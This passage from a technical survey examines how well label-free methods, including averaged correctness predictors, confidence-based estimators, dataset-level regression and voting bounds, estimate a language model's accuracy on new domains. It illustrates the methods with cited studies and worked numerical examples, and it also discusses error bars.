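| Gemma 3 12B | counts verdicts | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | counts verdicts | 0.314 | −0.139 |

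Strictly speaking, only the first two are averaged estimates, and neither worked on both datasets. Llama 3.1 8B was the only predictor with a clearly positive result on both. On the reviews, a baseline that used text similarity but no record of past errors reached 0.302, better than four of the six predictors.

These correlations are also uncertain. The correlation between random orderings of 14 domains has a standard deviation of 0.28, and the 15 results behind each average share nearly all their test domains, so they are far from independent.

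Predictors that judged individual items more accurately did not necessarily rank the cities better. On the tweets, the linear predictor's verdicts were correct 82.5% of the time, more often than those of any prompted model, but it ranked the cities worst. Llama's verdicts were correct only 64.4% of the time. The models under test were right on about 81% of the tweets, so a predictor that always answered "correct" would have had higher item accuracy than Llama, but it could not have ranked the cities.

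Rammouz and colleagues argue that ranking is easier when the domains differ more. The models' accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities but only 1.5 points across product categories. To test the explanation, they created artificial differences by treating every answer in one domain as correct and giving each further domain more errors than the last. In one version they placed the errors at random, and in the other they placed them only on items that the predictor had marked as mistakes.

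With random errors, the correlation rose gradually as the gaps between domains grew. When the errors fell on items that the predictor had marked, the ranking stayed more accurate at small gaps. In conditions like those of the tweets, correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. The random version supports the explanation based on spread. The other version shows how useful a predictor would be if its expected errors matched the real ones, but it assumes that match, so it can't show that real predictors have it.

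### Why the order can be right when the levels are wrong

Write A_d for the true accuracy in domain d. The averaged estimate is then

A_d + b + e_d

where b is the bias common to all domains and e_d is the part specific to domain d. When one compares two domains, b cancels and the difference between their e_d terms remains.

If the specific biases are unrelated to true accuracy, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy is

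r = σ_A / √(σ_A² + σ_e²)

where σ_A is the standard deviation of true accuracy across domains and σ_e is that of the specific biases. With a σ_e of 3 points, r is 0.68 if true accuracies vary as much as they did across the cities, and 0.45 if they vary as little as they did across the product categories. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases. If true accuracies vary by 20 points, r is still 0.89 with a σ_e of 10 points, although the estimates would then be off by about 8 points on average even without any common bias.

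When accuracies vary little, they are hard to rank but easy to estimate. The standard deviation across cities is 2.8 points, so estimating a city's accuracy as the average of the other cities' would be off by only about 2 points. For the product categories, the same method would be off by little more than 1 point. This source-average baseline is therefore hard to beat on these datasets, even though it doesn't help rank the cities or categories. Rammouz and colleagues report only rank correlations, so it's unclear whether any of their predictors came as close.

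Which biases cancel also depends on what one is ranking. In this example, the predictor overestimates both models' accuracy on medicine by 15 points and estimates their accuracy on law exactly.

| Model under test | True accuracy, law | True accuracy, medicine | Estimate, law | Estimate, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 60% | 65% |

The team would correctly choose model A in both domains, but would wrongly conclude that both models are better at medicine than at law. If the predictor were instead 15 points too optimistic about model B in both domains, the team would rank the domains correctly but choose the wrong model. Success at selecting models, as in the HELM experiment, is therefore weak evidence that a method can rank domains.

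### Estimation error on unseen science benchmarks

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) directly measured the error of the averaged estimate on ten mathematics and science benchmarks, using nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Their correctness predictor uses the model's token probabilities. At each step of an answer, they computed the entropy, −Σ p log p, of the 20 most likely next tokens. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when several are about equally likely. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, while two with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06.

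They summarised the entropies over each answer with ten statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and several quantiles. They trained a random forest on these statistics to predict whether the answer was right, then averaged its outputs over each new benchmark. Before looking at the results, they chose two pairs of source benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems) with OlympiadBench (competition problems), and MATH with SciBench, both of medium difficulty. The table gives the mean absolute error over the eight remaining benchmarks, in percentage points, and the correlation between estimated and true accuracy.

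| Model under test | Error, GSM8K + OlympiadBench | Correlation | Error, MATH + SciBench | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.94 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 0.93 | 13 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.90 | 17 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 0.98 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.98 |
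| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.98 | 13 | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 0.83 | 19 | 0.94 |

The errors average about 9 points for the first pair and 14 for the second. Nearly all the correlations are above 0.9, but they are a poor guide to the size of the errors. For Phi-3.5-mini, the correlation is 0.99 with either pair, but the error is three times as large with the second. For Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, the second pair gives a higher correlation but a larger error.

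Memoli Buffa and Del Corro don't report the source-average baseline, but we can roughly estimate its error from their figures. The nine models' average accuracy was 64% on GSM8K and OlympiadBench together, and 22% on the pooled questions of four of the eight target benchmarks. The baseline would therefore be about 42 points too high on those four. Even if it were exactly right on the other four, its mean error would be about 20 points, more than twice the averaged estimate's. This is good evidence that a trained predictor can detect large changes in difficulty.

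Marking a small random sample of answers would still estimate accuracy about as well, except in Phi-3.5-mini's case. When accuracy is near 50%, marking about 20 answers gives an average error of 9 points, and marking eight or nine gives 14. Matching Phi-3.5-mini's error of 3 points would take roughly 180 answers.

The results also confirm that AUROC is a poor guide to the error of the average. Across all combinations of model and held-out benchmark, AUROC explained 0.5% of the variation in the error for the first pair of sources and 9.7% for the second. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro suggest that the predictions are noisy but calibrated, so the noise cancels in the average. That explanation fits Phi-3.5-mini with the first pair of sources, but average errors of 13 points or more show that the predictions are often far from mean calibration.

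### The choice of source benchmarks

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained predictors on every possible set of one to four benchmarks. Depending on the model under test, the median error was between 20 and 27 points with one training benchmark and between 6 and 16 with four.

The choice of training benchmarks mattered more than their number. The best of the 45 possible pairs was GSM8K with OlympiadBench, with a median error of 8.7 points, and the best set of four was hardly better, at 8.6. The worst pair, GPQA with LiveMathBench, had an error of 25.9 points, and the worst set of four still had 19.1. All the worst sets contained only hard benchmarks, on which the models got at most 22% of the questions right. By comparison, changing the type of classifier or the set of statistics changed the median error by at most about 4 points.

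Errors were lowest when the models got between 40% and 65% of the source questions right. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro attribute this to the predictor seeing enough successes and enough failures. There may also be a simpler reason. Average accuracy ranged from 11% on LiveMathBench to well above 64% on GSM8K, so an estimate that stays too close to the source average is off by less when that average is in the middle. The team with the law questions has the answers to its source tasks, so it can check whether its model's accuracy on them falls in this range before training a predictor.

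### Categories of chat conversations

The same nine models also answered real user requests in 11 categories, such as creative writing. The requests have no reference answers, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained the predictor on scores from a judge model, GPT-5.4-Mini. They held out each category in turn and compared the average prediction with the judge's average score.

As with held-out benchmarks, leaving out a low-scoring category raises the average of the rest. If M is the mean score of all 11 categories and s is the score of the one held out, the source-average baseline is (11M − s)/10. Its correlation with the true scores is therefore exactly −1, however small its errors are. To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted the average of the ten training categories from each prediction. The adjusted predictions can rank the categories but no longer estimate their scores.

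For Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma models, the correlation with the judge's scores was between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five it was between −0.22 and 0.54, and the 95% confidence intervals all included zero. A predictor that used only the length of the response had a correlation of at most 0.40, except for Llama, where it reached 0.75, so length was not the main reason for the good results. Good results in mathematics and science did not reliably predict good results on the conversations. Ministral 3 3B had a correlation of 0.98 on the science benchmarks when the first pair of sources was used, but −0.22 on the conversations.

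## Comparisons with the model's own confidence and with dataset-level regression

Training a correctness predictor is worthwhile only if the average of its predictions is more accurate than simpler estimates from the same data. One of these is the source-average baseline. Most of the others start from the model's own confidence in its answers, such as the probability it assigns to the option it chose.

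### The rival estimators

Let c(x) be the model's confidence in its answer to question x, and let A_source be its accuracy on the source tasks. C_source and C_target are its average confidence on the source tasks and the target domain, respectively. In this example, the team has graded answers to 1,000 contract questions and wants to estimate the model's accuracy on its 1,000 law questions. Every question has two options, and the model's confidence takes only three values.

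| Confidence | Contract questions | Share of these the model gets right | Law questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 85% | 300 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 70% | 300 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 50% | 400 |

The model gets 700 contract questions right, so A_source is 70%, and C_source is 86%. If answers at each confidence level are correct as often on law as on contracts, the true accuracy on the law questions is 66.5%. A correctness predictor that uses only the confidence and learns the three rates gives exactly this estimate.

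*Average confidence* is C_target, or (1/n) Σ c(x_i). It needs no source tasks, but here it is 84%, because the model is overconfident.

*Difference of confidences* starts from source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

estimate = A_source − (C_source − C_target)

This gives 70% − (86% − 84%) = 68%. Overconfidence cancels out if it is the same number of percentage points in both domains. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues proposed this method for image classifiers in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). They also trained a linear regression on artificially altered images, using the difference in confidence as its input. On images that differed for natural reasons, the regression cut the error in estimated accuracy by nearly half compared with other methods.

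*Temperature scaling* corrects the confidences before averaging them. It divides the model's logits z (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by a constant τ:

p_k = exp(z_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

A τ above 1 makes the model less confident. One usually fits τ by minimising the cross-entropy loss, but Fu and colleagues fit it to the average confidence on the source tasks. In the example, a τ of about 2.3 lowers C_source to 70%. It changes the three confidences to 0.78, 0.68 and 0.62, which average 68% on the law questions.

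*Average thresholded confidence*, introduced by Garg and colleagues, uses a cut-off t chosen so that the share of source items with confidence above t equals A_source. The accuracy estimate is the share of target items with confidence above t. In the example, 70% of the contract questions are above the cut-off for any t between 0.75 and 0.85. The estimate is 60% because 60% of the law questions are above it. Unlike the thresholded score of Shnitzer and colleagues, this method fits the cut-off to the source accuracy.

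The cut-off misjudges many individual answers, and the method relies on the errors in each direction cancelling out. On the contract questions, it counts 150 wrong answers as right and 150 right answers as wrong. On the law questions, the numbers are 135 and 200, so the estimate is 6.5 points too low.

*Dataset-level regression* treats each source dataset as one training example. One sorts the model's confidences on the dataset, takes d evenly spaced percentiles q_1, …, q_d, and trains a function h to predict the dataset's accuracy:

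estimate = h(q_1, …, q_d)

If a correctness predictor uses only the model's confidence, its averaged estimate is roughly (1/d) Σ g(q_j), which is a special case of this formula. The average treats a confidence of 0.85 the same way in every dataset. A regression can learn that 0.85 suggests higher accuracy in a dataset where most confidences are low, and lower accuracy where most are high. But the regression needs many source datasets, because a dataset of 1,000 graded contract questions gives the predictor 1,000 training examples and the regression only one.

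### Results from 2023 on 91 datasets

In 2023, Fu and colleagues compared these methods (apart from difference of confidences) on four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, LLaMA and OPT in two sizes each. Each prompt included a few solved examples before the question. They used three collections of datasets: the subjects of MMLU, other multiple-choice tests, and closed-book questions, which the model answers in its own words. Pairing each model with each collection gave 12 settings. In each setting, they held out a fifth of the datasets at a time and trained the regression on the rest.

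The 42,360 observations of accuracy come from only 91 datasets, and most of them repeat a dataset with a different prompt. The regression therefore had far less variety to learn from than the total suggests.

The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The regression is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and was the best overall of three regression types.

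| Method | MMLU | Other multiple choice | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 4.7 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Source-average baseline | 5.7 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Average confidence | 6.3 | 9.0 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 7.0 | 6.9 | – |
| Average thresholded confidence | 22.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

Thresholding was off by 20 to 38 points in every setting. The regression beat every baseline in 8 of the 12 settings according to the preprint by Fu and colleagues, and in 7 according to the published abstract. Some margins were tiny. With LLaMA-13B on MMLU, for example, the regression was off by 5.0 points and average confidence by 5.1. Four of the wins were on closed-book questions, where the regression was compared with a weaker set of baselines. Confidence there is a log-probability, which can't be averaged into an accuracy, so only the source average and thresholding were available. Fu and colleagues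 also scored these answers by word overlap with the reference (F1) instead of as right or wrong.

On average, the regression was as precise as labeling 40 answers per task. Two settings, both with OPT models on the other multiple-choice tests, raise this average because the regression was equivalent to 128 labels in each. The other ten settings average about 22 labels, and the median over all 12 is 32. With LLaMA-13B, the regression was equivalent to only 8 labels on two of the three collections.

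Fu and colleagues also tried giving the regression information about the questions, using the model's final-layer activations averaged over each dataset, but this did not help. The mean error over all settings and regression types was 6.3 points with confidences alone, 7.4 with confidences and activations together, and 8.3 with activations alone. The extra inputs probably made the regression overfit more because there were so few datasets.

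### Why the source average is hard to beat

On MMLU, the source-average baseline had the lowest error for three of the four models. As with the cities and product categories, its error depends on how much accuracy varies. If accuracies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and there are many source tasks, the baseline is off by about 0.8σ on average. For OPT-6.7B, σ was 4.4 points, so the expected error was 3.5 points, which matches the actual error. The model scored 27% on average, barely above the 25% it would get by guessing, so there were few real differences between subjects to detect. LLaMA-13B scored 46% on average with a σ of 11.7 points, and the baseline was off by 9.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the regression.

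The team can check this for its own model before training anything. The earlier scores were 80% on contracts, 75% on tax and 64% on medicine. Estimating each score as the mean of the other two gives errors of 10.5, 3 and 13.5 points, an average of 9. A predictor does not improve on this baseline unless its average error in the same leave-one-task-out test is below 9 points.

Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data*, found a similar ranking of the methods. They tested five models on 13 tasks with open-ended answers. Their regression used the probability of the model's answer and the probability it assigned to the text of the question. Its best version had an overall error of 4.7 points, about the same as estimating accuracy from 64 marked answers, compared with 6.7 for the source average. Thresholding was off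 by 31 to 41 points, depending on the model. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the test tasks were entirely absent from training, so the regression's error may be higher than 4.7 points in a new domain.

### AEBench and sampling noise

*On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, called AEBench, of 12 methods on ten datasets with an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. Seven datasets require choosing a label or an option, and three require finding an answer in a text. In the main experiment, the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

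| Method | Seven choice datasets | Three text-answer datasets | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 19.7 | 49.6 | 28.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.3 | 49.3 | 19.2 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Source-average baseline | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Linear regression on entropy | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The 28.7-point error makes average confidence look worse than it is. On the three text-answer datasets, "confidence" is a log-probability rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and there is no reason to expect its average to equal the score. The 19.7-point error on the other seven datasets is a fairer measure, and temperature scaling removes about two thirds of it.

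Even so, average confidence did worse here than in the 2023 experiment. On MMLU it was off by 18 points, compared with 5 to 8 for the older models. Fu and colleagues had left out instruction-tuned models partly because tuning might damage calibration, and this result fits their concern. The two experiments differ in other ways, so tuning may not fully explain the larger error.

Hu and colleagues conclude that regressions on measures of uncertainty, such as entropy, perform best. But a regression on the share of confidences above 0.8 had the same error, 3.4 points, and all of these beat the source average by only 0.1 points. The type of regression mattered far more than the choice of input. A small neural network was off by about 70 points with most inputs. The model's average score on the ten datasets is 71%, so the network was apparently estimating close to 0% every time.

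Much of the remaining error is probably sampling noise. The source average comes from the same dataset as the test questions, so it should be almost exactly right for the dataset as a whole. It is off mainly because each test subset happens to contain more or fewer questions that the model gets right. For a subset of m questions and an accuracy of p, this chance error averages about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

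The paper's main text doesn't give m. If m were 100, the formula would predict an average error of about 3.5 points over the ten datasets, the same as the baseline's, so sampling noise could account for all of the baseline's error.

A predictor that takes the questions as input can remove a little of this noise, because it can detect when a subset has unusually many hard ones. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, p(1 − p) in the formula becomes its Brier score. With 100 questions, the average error is then 3.1 points for the calibrated predictor in the original law example, compared with 3.7 for a constant output of 0.7. AEBench's main experiment therefore could not have shown a large advantage for any method over the source average. The clearest gain was on CosmosQA, a reading test, where the regression on entropy cut the error from 3.4 points to 2.3.

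### Transfer between datasets

Hu and colleagues tested what happens when the source and target datasets differ, using 48 pairs of datasets. They report that error increased most from CosmosQA to a summarisation dataset (740%) and from SQuAD to the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA (746%). These percentages appear to be ratios rather than increases. The errors were 24.9 and 26.2 points, about 7.4 and 7.5 times the lowest errors on the same targets in the main experiment, so the increases are closer to 640%.

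Even these are the errors of the best method for each pair, which Hu and colleagues identified using the correct answers. With more than 30 candidates, one will often come close to the true accuracy by luck. The best method's error averaged 5.9 points over the 42 pairs of choice datasets. The source average would be off by about 10 points, judging from the published accuracies. A team that had to pick one method in advance would have an error larger than 5.9 points, but the published chart doesn't show how much larger.

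Linear regression was the best method for 20 pairs and thresholding for 8. This comparison favors linear regression, which had at least seven sets of inputs, and so at least seven chances to be best for each pair, while thresholding had one.

The transfer from CosmosQA to summarisation shows why confidence can fail completely. The model scored 86% on CosmosQA and 61% on the summarisation dataset. If average confidence always overestimated accuracy, as Hu and colleagues' account of overconfidence suggests, it was about 92% on CosmosQA and 95% on summarisation, so it rose while accuracy fell by 25 points. The best method was off by as much as the source average was, and a correctness predictor that used only confidence would also have overestimated accuracy.

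AEBench doesn't include difference of confidences, but the same figures allow a rough test of it. The method's error is the change in overconfidence from source to target. On the seven choice datasets, overconfidence ranged from 6 to 35 points, and the average difference between two datasets was 11 points, so the method would have done slightly worse than the source average. It assumes that overconfidence is constant, which may be reasonable when the task stays the same and the photographs get blurrier, but doesn't hold between a reading test and a summarisation test.

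### Why thresholding works in some studies

Thresholding was off by 20 to 41 points in the first two studies and by 4.4 points in AEBench's main experiment, most likely because the cut-offs came from different sources. AEBench took its cut-off from other questions in the same dataset, while Fu and colleagues applied the cut-off from each source dataset to a different dataset and averaged the resulting estimates.

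A cut-off is sensitive to the scale of the confidences. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions in an easy test and its confidence is above 0.97 on 90% of them, so the cut-off is 0.97. On a harder test, its confidences are all between 0.60 and 0.95. None exceeds the cut-off, so the estimate is 0%, even if the model gets most of the questions right. Average confidence on the harder test must be between 60% and 95%, so the same change of scale causes a smaller error.

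Closed-book answers make this worse, because longer answers have lower log-probabilities. A cut-off chosen on a task with one-word answers will reject nearly every full-sentence answer.

Garg and colleagues designed thresholding for tasks that stay the same while the inputs change, such as recognising the same objects in distorted images. On such tasks it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) supports this on four altered or newly collected image sets. Thresholding had relative errors of 3% to 16%, lower than those of average confidence on all four sets and lower than those of difference of confidences on three. Like any method, thresholding must still fail under some shifts.

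### Stated confidence

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is even without access to its token probabilities. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a specific kiosk on a given day.

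The expected calibration error ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and was below 0.10 for eight of the 15 models. This error is an upper limit on the gap between a model's average stated confidence and its true accuracy, so for those eight models the average was within 10 points of the true accuracy without any source tasks. For Flash-Lite the gap was probably close to the limit of 34 points, because it was overconfident on every kind of question except the unknowable ones.

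Larger models tended to have better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, had the worst score of all 15. Newer models have since replaced most of the 15, so a team would need some graded answers to find out how overconfident its own model is.

The direction of the error also varies. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, but in the experiment with 1,140 Python tasks every model was overconfident. So a team can't correct stated confidence by subtracting a standard amount.

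Where token probabilities are available, they usually rank answers better than stated confidence does. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) tested eleven open models on five classification datasets. Confidence from token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers. Better ranking helps a correctness predictor that takes confidence as an input, since training can correct the scale, but the average of the raw confidences may be no closer to the true accuracy.

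Average confidence can also indicate which tasks a model is good at. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabelled items correlated strongly with its AUROC on that task. AUROC measures how well the model ranks cases, not how accurate it is.

### Tests against an averaged predictor

Most of these experiments compare the alternatives with one another. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared an averaged predictor directly with thresholding, on the mathematics and science benchmarks described earlier. When they trained on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, their random forest and the best version of thresholding both had an error of 9 points. When they trained on MATH and SciBench, thresholding did better, and its best versions also had the lower error overall. Part of this advantage may come from picking the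 best of several versions after seeing the results.

This result also qualifies the explanation based on transfer, because the cut-off came from other benchmarks and still worked about as well as a trained predictor. The benchmarks all consist of mathematics or science problems, so the scale of the scores may change less between them than between the datasets of Fu and colleagues. A random forest can also overfit two source benchmarks in ways a single cut-off can't, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that more flexible predictors need more careful training.

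Rammouz and colleagues compared averaged predictors with average confidence, but only for ranking domains. They averaged GPT-4o-mini's confidence in its own labels, whichever model they were testing. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.25 for the tweets and 0.16 for the reviews. The trained RoBERTa predictor did better on the tweets and worse on the reviews, while the trained linear predictor did the reverse.

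The case for averaging a trained predictor is therefore weaker than its results on individual questions suggest. A predictor whose only input is the model's confidence has not been shown to beat a fitted cut-off, and like the cut-off, it fails when the meaning of confidence changes between tasks. A predictor that also takes the question and answer as input has more information and could detect a change from reading to summarising. These studies do not test whether this makes its average more accurate on a new task. Fu, Wang and Hu and their colleagues did not include an averaged predictor among their methods.

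A direct test would hold out whole tasks and compare four methods on them: a text-reading predictor, difference of confidences, a dataset-level regression and the source average. The model's accuracy would need to vary widely across these tasks, because otherwise the source average would predict it well simply because it barely changes. Each task would also need about 1,000 questions, which would reduce the chance error to little more than 1 point, enough to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points between methods.

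## Error bars: what they include and how often they contain the truth

With 1,000 questions, chance error is little more than 1 point, yet the averaged estimate can be off by 10 points. A team that reports 70% therefore needs to give a range as well. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of the cases where people use the method. Its *coverage* is the share of cases in which it actually does. Coverage falls below 95% when the interval leaves out a source of error.

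The averaged estimate has three sources of error. By chance, the model under test may do better or worse than expected on the particular questions in the target domain. The predictor would have turned out differently with other source training data. Misfit and relation shift make the predictor overestimate accuracy in some domains and underestimate it in others. Adding unlabelled questions from the target domain reduces only the error due to chance.

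### Luck on a finite set of questions

Suppose that g(x_i) is the exact chance that the model is right on question i, and that the outcomes are independent. Each outcome y_i is then a Bernoulli variable, like the toss of a biased coin, with mean g(x_i) and variance g(x_i)(1 − g(x_i)). The variances of independent variables add up, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n²:

Var[(1/n) Σ y_i] = Σ g(x_i)(1 − g(x_i)) / n²

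In the law example, g is 0.9 for 600 questions and 0.4 for 400. The sum of g(1 − g) is 600 × 0.09 + 400 × 0.24 = 150, so the variance is 150/1,000² and the standard error is 1.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 70% estimate, from 67.6% to 72.4%.

After the legislature amended the statute, the true accuracy was 62%, well outside this interval. The formula calculates the variance from g itself, so the interval doesn't account for errors in g. With 100,000 such questions, the interval would run from 69.8% to 70.2%, even further from the true accuracy.

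For small sets of questions, one can replace the bell curve with the exact distribution of the number of right answers, called the Poisson binomial. Kivimäki and colleagues tested these exact intervals in their simulation with calibrated scores. They ran 10,000 trials at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 500, and roughly 95% of the intervals contained the sample's true accuracy, both before and after a shift in the mix of scores. They note that the intervals leave out the uncertainty from mistakes in the training labels and from the scores being only estimates of probabilities.

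This interval is for accuracy on these 1,000 questions. If the team wants the model's accuracy on law questions in general, and g is still perfect, the standard error is √(Var(g)/n), or 0.8 points. Marking all 1,000 answers would give a standard error of 1.4 points, because the share of right answers also depends on luck in the individual answers. A perfect predictor, which no real one is, would therefore give a smaller standard error than a full answer key when estimating general accuracy.

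### The same interval on shifted data

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, tested average confidence on eight real tabular datasets. They trained a classifier on each, then drew 1,000 samples of 500 records from familiar data and 1,000 more such samples from shifted data. The table gives the error of average confidence in percentage points.

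| Dataset | Error, familiar data | Error, shifted data | True accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.01 | 31.6 | 58.6% |
| Hypertension | 0.41 | 6.21 | 60.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.19 | 3.63 | 83.3% |
| Hospital readmission | 0.39 | 1.94 | 62.5% |
| Income | 0.29 | 1.69 | 81.3% |
| Food stamps | 0.18 | 1.60 | 82.6% |
| Unemployment | 0.04 | 0.14 | 96.2% |
| College scorecard | 0.03 | 0.05 | 87.9% |

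The paper calls these figures mean absolute errors, but chance alone would make the typical error on 500 records much larger than 0.01 points. The figures must be averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so they measure bias.

The paper reports coverage only for simulated data, where it was again close to the target, but one can estimate it roughly for the real datasets. If the average confidence is p, the 95% interval for 500 records extends at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/500) on either side, which is never more than 4.4 points. On ASSISTments and hypertension, the bias on shifted data is larger than that, so the interval would miss the true accuracy more than half the time. The same is true of diabetes, where p is further from 50% and the interval extends at most about 3.5 points on either side, slightly less than the bias of 3.63. With 50,000 records, the intervals would be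 ten times narrower, and the bias would be larger than their half-width on six of the eight datasets.

### Questions with related errors

The variance formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If ten questions are about the same court case, their outcomes are not independent, because a model that misreads the case will tend to get several wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for such groups. On popular tests of language models, these can be more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors.

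*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test with 600 requests based on 60 originals, writes out the correction. If s_i is the score on request i and s̄ is the mean score, the clustered variance is

SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all pairs of different requests from the same original. For the averaged estimate, the relevant deviation is y_i − g(x_i), because a group of hard questions does no harm if g already gives them low probabilities. Calculating these deviations requires the correct answers, so the team has to measure them on the source tasks and assume that they are similarly related in the target domain.

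If every group has m questions and the deviations within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 1,000 law questions cover 100 cases with ten questions each, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is then 2.8, so the standard error rises from 1.2 to 2.0 points and the interval becomes 66.0% to 74.0%, which still excludes 62%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that even the clustered interval may be too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

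In the extreme case, a bias affects the whole domain, so all the questions form one group. The variance then levels off at about ρ times the average of g(1 − g), however many questions the team adds. In the law example that average is 0.15, so a correlation of only 0.03 leaves a standard error of nearly 7 points.

### Noise in training the predictor

The *bootstrap* can measure how much the estimate depends on the source data. Each round draws a new training set at random from the original one, with replacement, retrains the predictor on it, and averages the predictor's outputs over the target domain. After many rounds, the standard deviation of the estimates measures the training noise.

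If one resamples individual questions with replacement, nearly every source task appears in every training set, so the error bar only shows how the estimate would vary with other questions from the same tasks. Resampling whole tasks shows how it would vary with other tasks. With 20 source tasks, each resample contains about 13 different tasks on average.

For example, the source-average baseline averages the earlier scores of 80%, 75% and 64% on three source tasks to get 73%. With 1,000 questions in each task, resampling questions gives this average a standard error of 0.8 points, while resampling tasks gives 3.9 points.

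Even 3.9 points understates the likely error on law, because it measures the uncertainty in the average of such tasks, not how far a single new task may be from that average. The three scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so the baseline's error on a fourth task from the same pool has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) raises the same problem with predictions of a model's loss, where a bootstrap interval narrows as data points are added but a new observation still varies around the fitted curve.

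Resampling tasks matters because results can depend heavily on the choice of source benchmarks. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's experiments, the median error with the worst pair was about three times that with the best. Resampling questions within any one pair would not have revealed this difference.

Retraining a large predictor hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train an *ensemble* of a few predictors instead. These use the same data but different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. Their disagreement reflects randomness in training but not the choice of source tasks.

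### Voting bounds

An early method for putting a range around a label-free estimate used such an ensemble. In *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*, Yao and Koller (2023) fine-tuned T5, a small language model, to convert sentences into formal structures such as logical forms or part-of-speech tags. For each task they trained five correctness predictors, called *discriminators*, each of which reads a sentence and T5's output and labels the output right or wrong. T5 made almost no mistakes on its training sentences by the end of its training, so they took the discriminators' examples of wrong outputs from earlier stages.

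The lower bound on accuracy is the share of outputs that all five discriminators accept, and the upper bound is the share that at least one accepts. If 60 out of 100 outputs are accepted by all five, and 75 are accepted by at least one, the bounds are 60% and 75%.

The true accuracy was between the bounds on 9 of 10 test sets when the discriminators were also T5 models, on 8 when they were built from RoBERTa, another small model, and on all 10 when they were built from the larger Vicuna-7B. The table shows four of the results for the T5 discriminators.

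| Test set | Lower bound | Upper bound | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS (logical forms) | 90.2% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| TOP (weather requests) | 66.0% | 82.3% | 73.0% |
| POS-Brown (part-of-speech tags) | 37.8% | 86.2% | 61.0% |
| POS-COGS (part-of-speech tags) | 86.2% | 87.9% | 85.7% |

The bounds on COGS are tight and correct. Those on POS-Brown are also correct, but they are 48 points apart, so they would be little help in deciding whether to rely on the model. On POS-COGS the lower bound is 0.5 points too high. Over the ten test sets, the average distance between the bounds was 24 points for T5, 30 for RoBERTa and 31 for Vicuna, so Vicuna's bounds were always correct partly because they were wide.

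The published recall figures explain the miss on POS-COGS. About 1.5% of T5's outputs there were wrong but accepted by all five discriminators, while only 1.1% were right but rejected by at least one. The lower bound is too high whenever the first share exceeds the second. Voting can't correct a mistake that all the discriminators make, and they are likely to share mistakes because they learned from the same examples.

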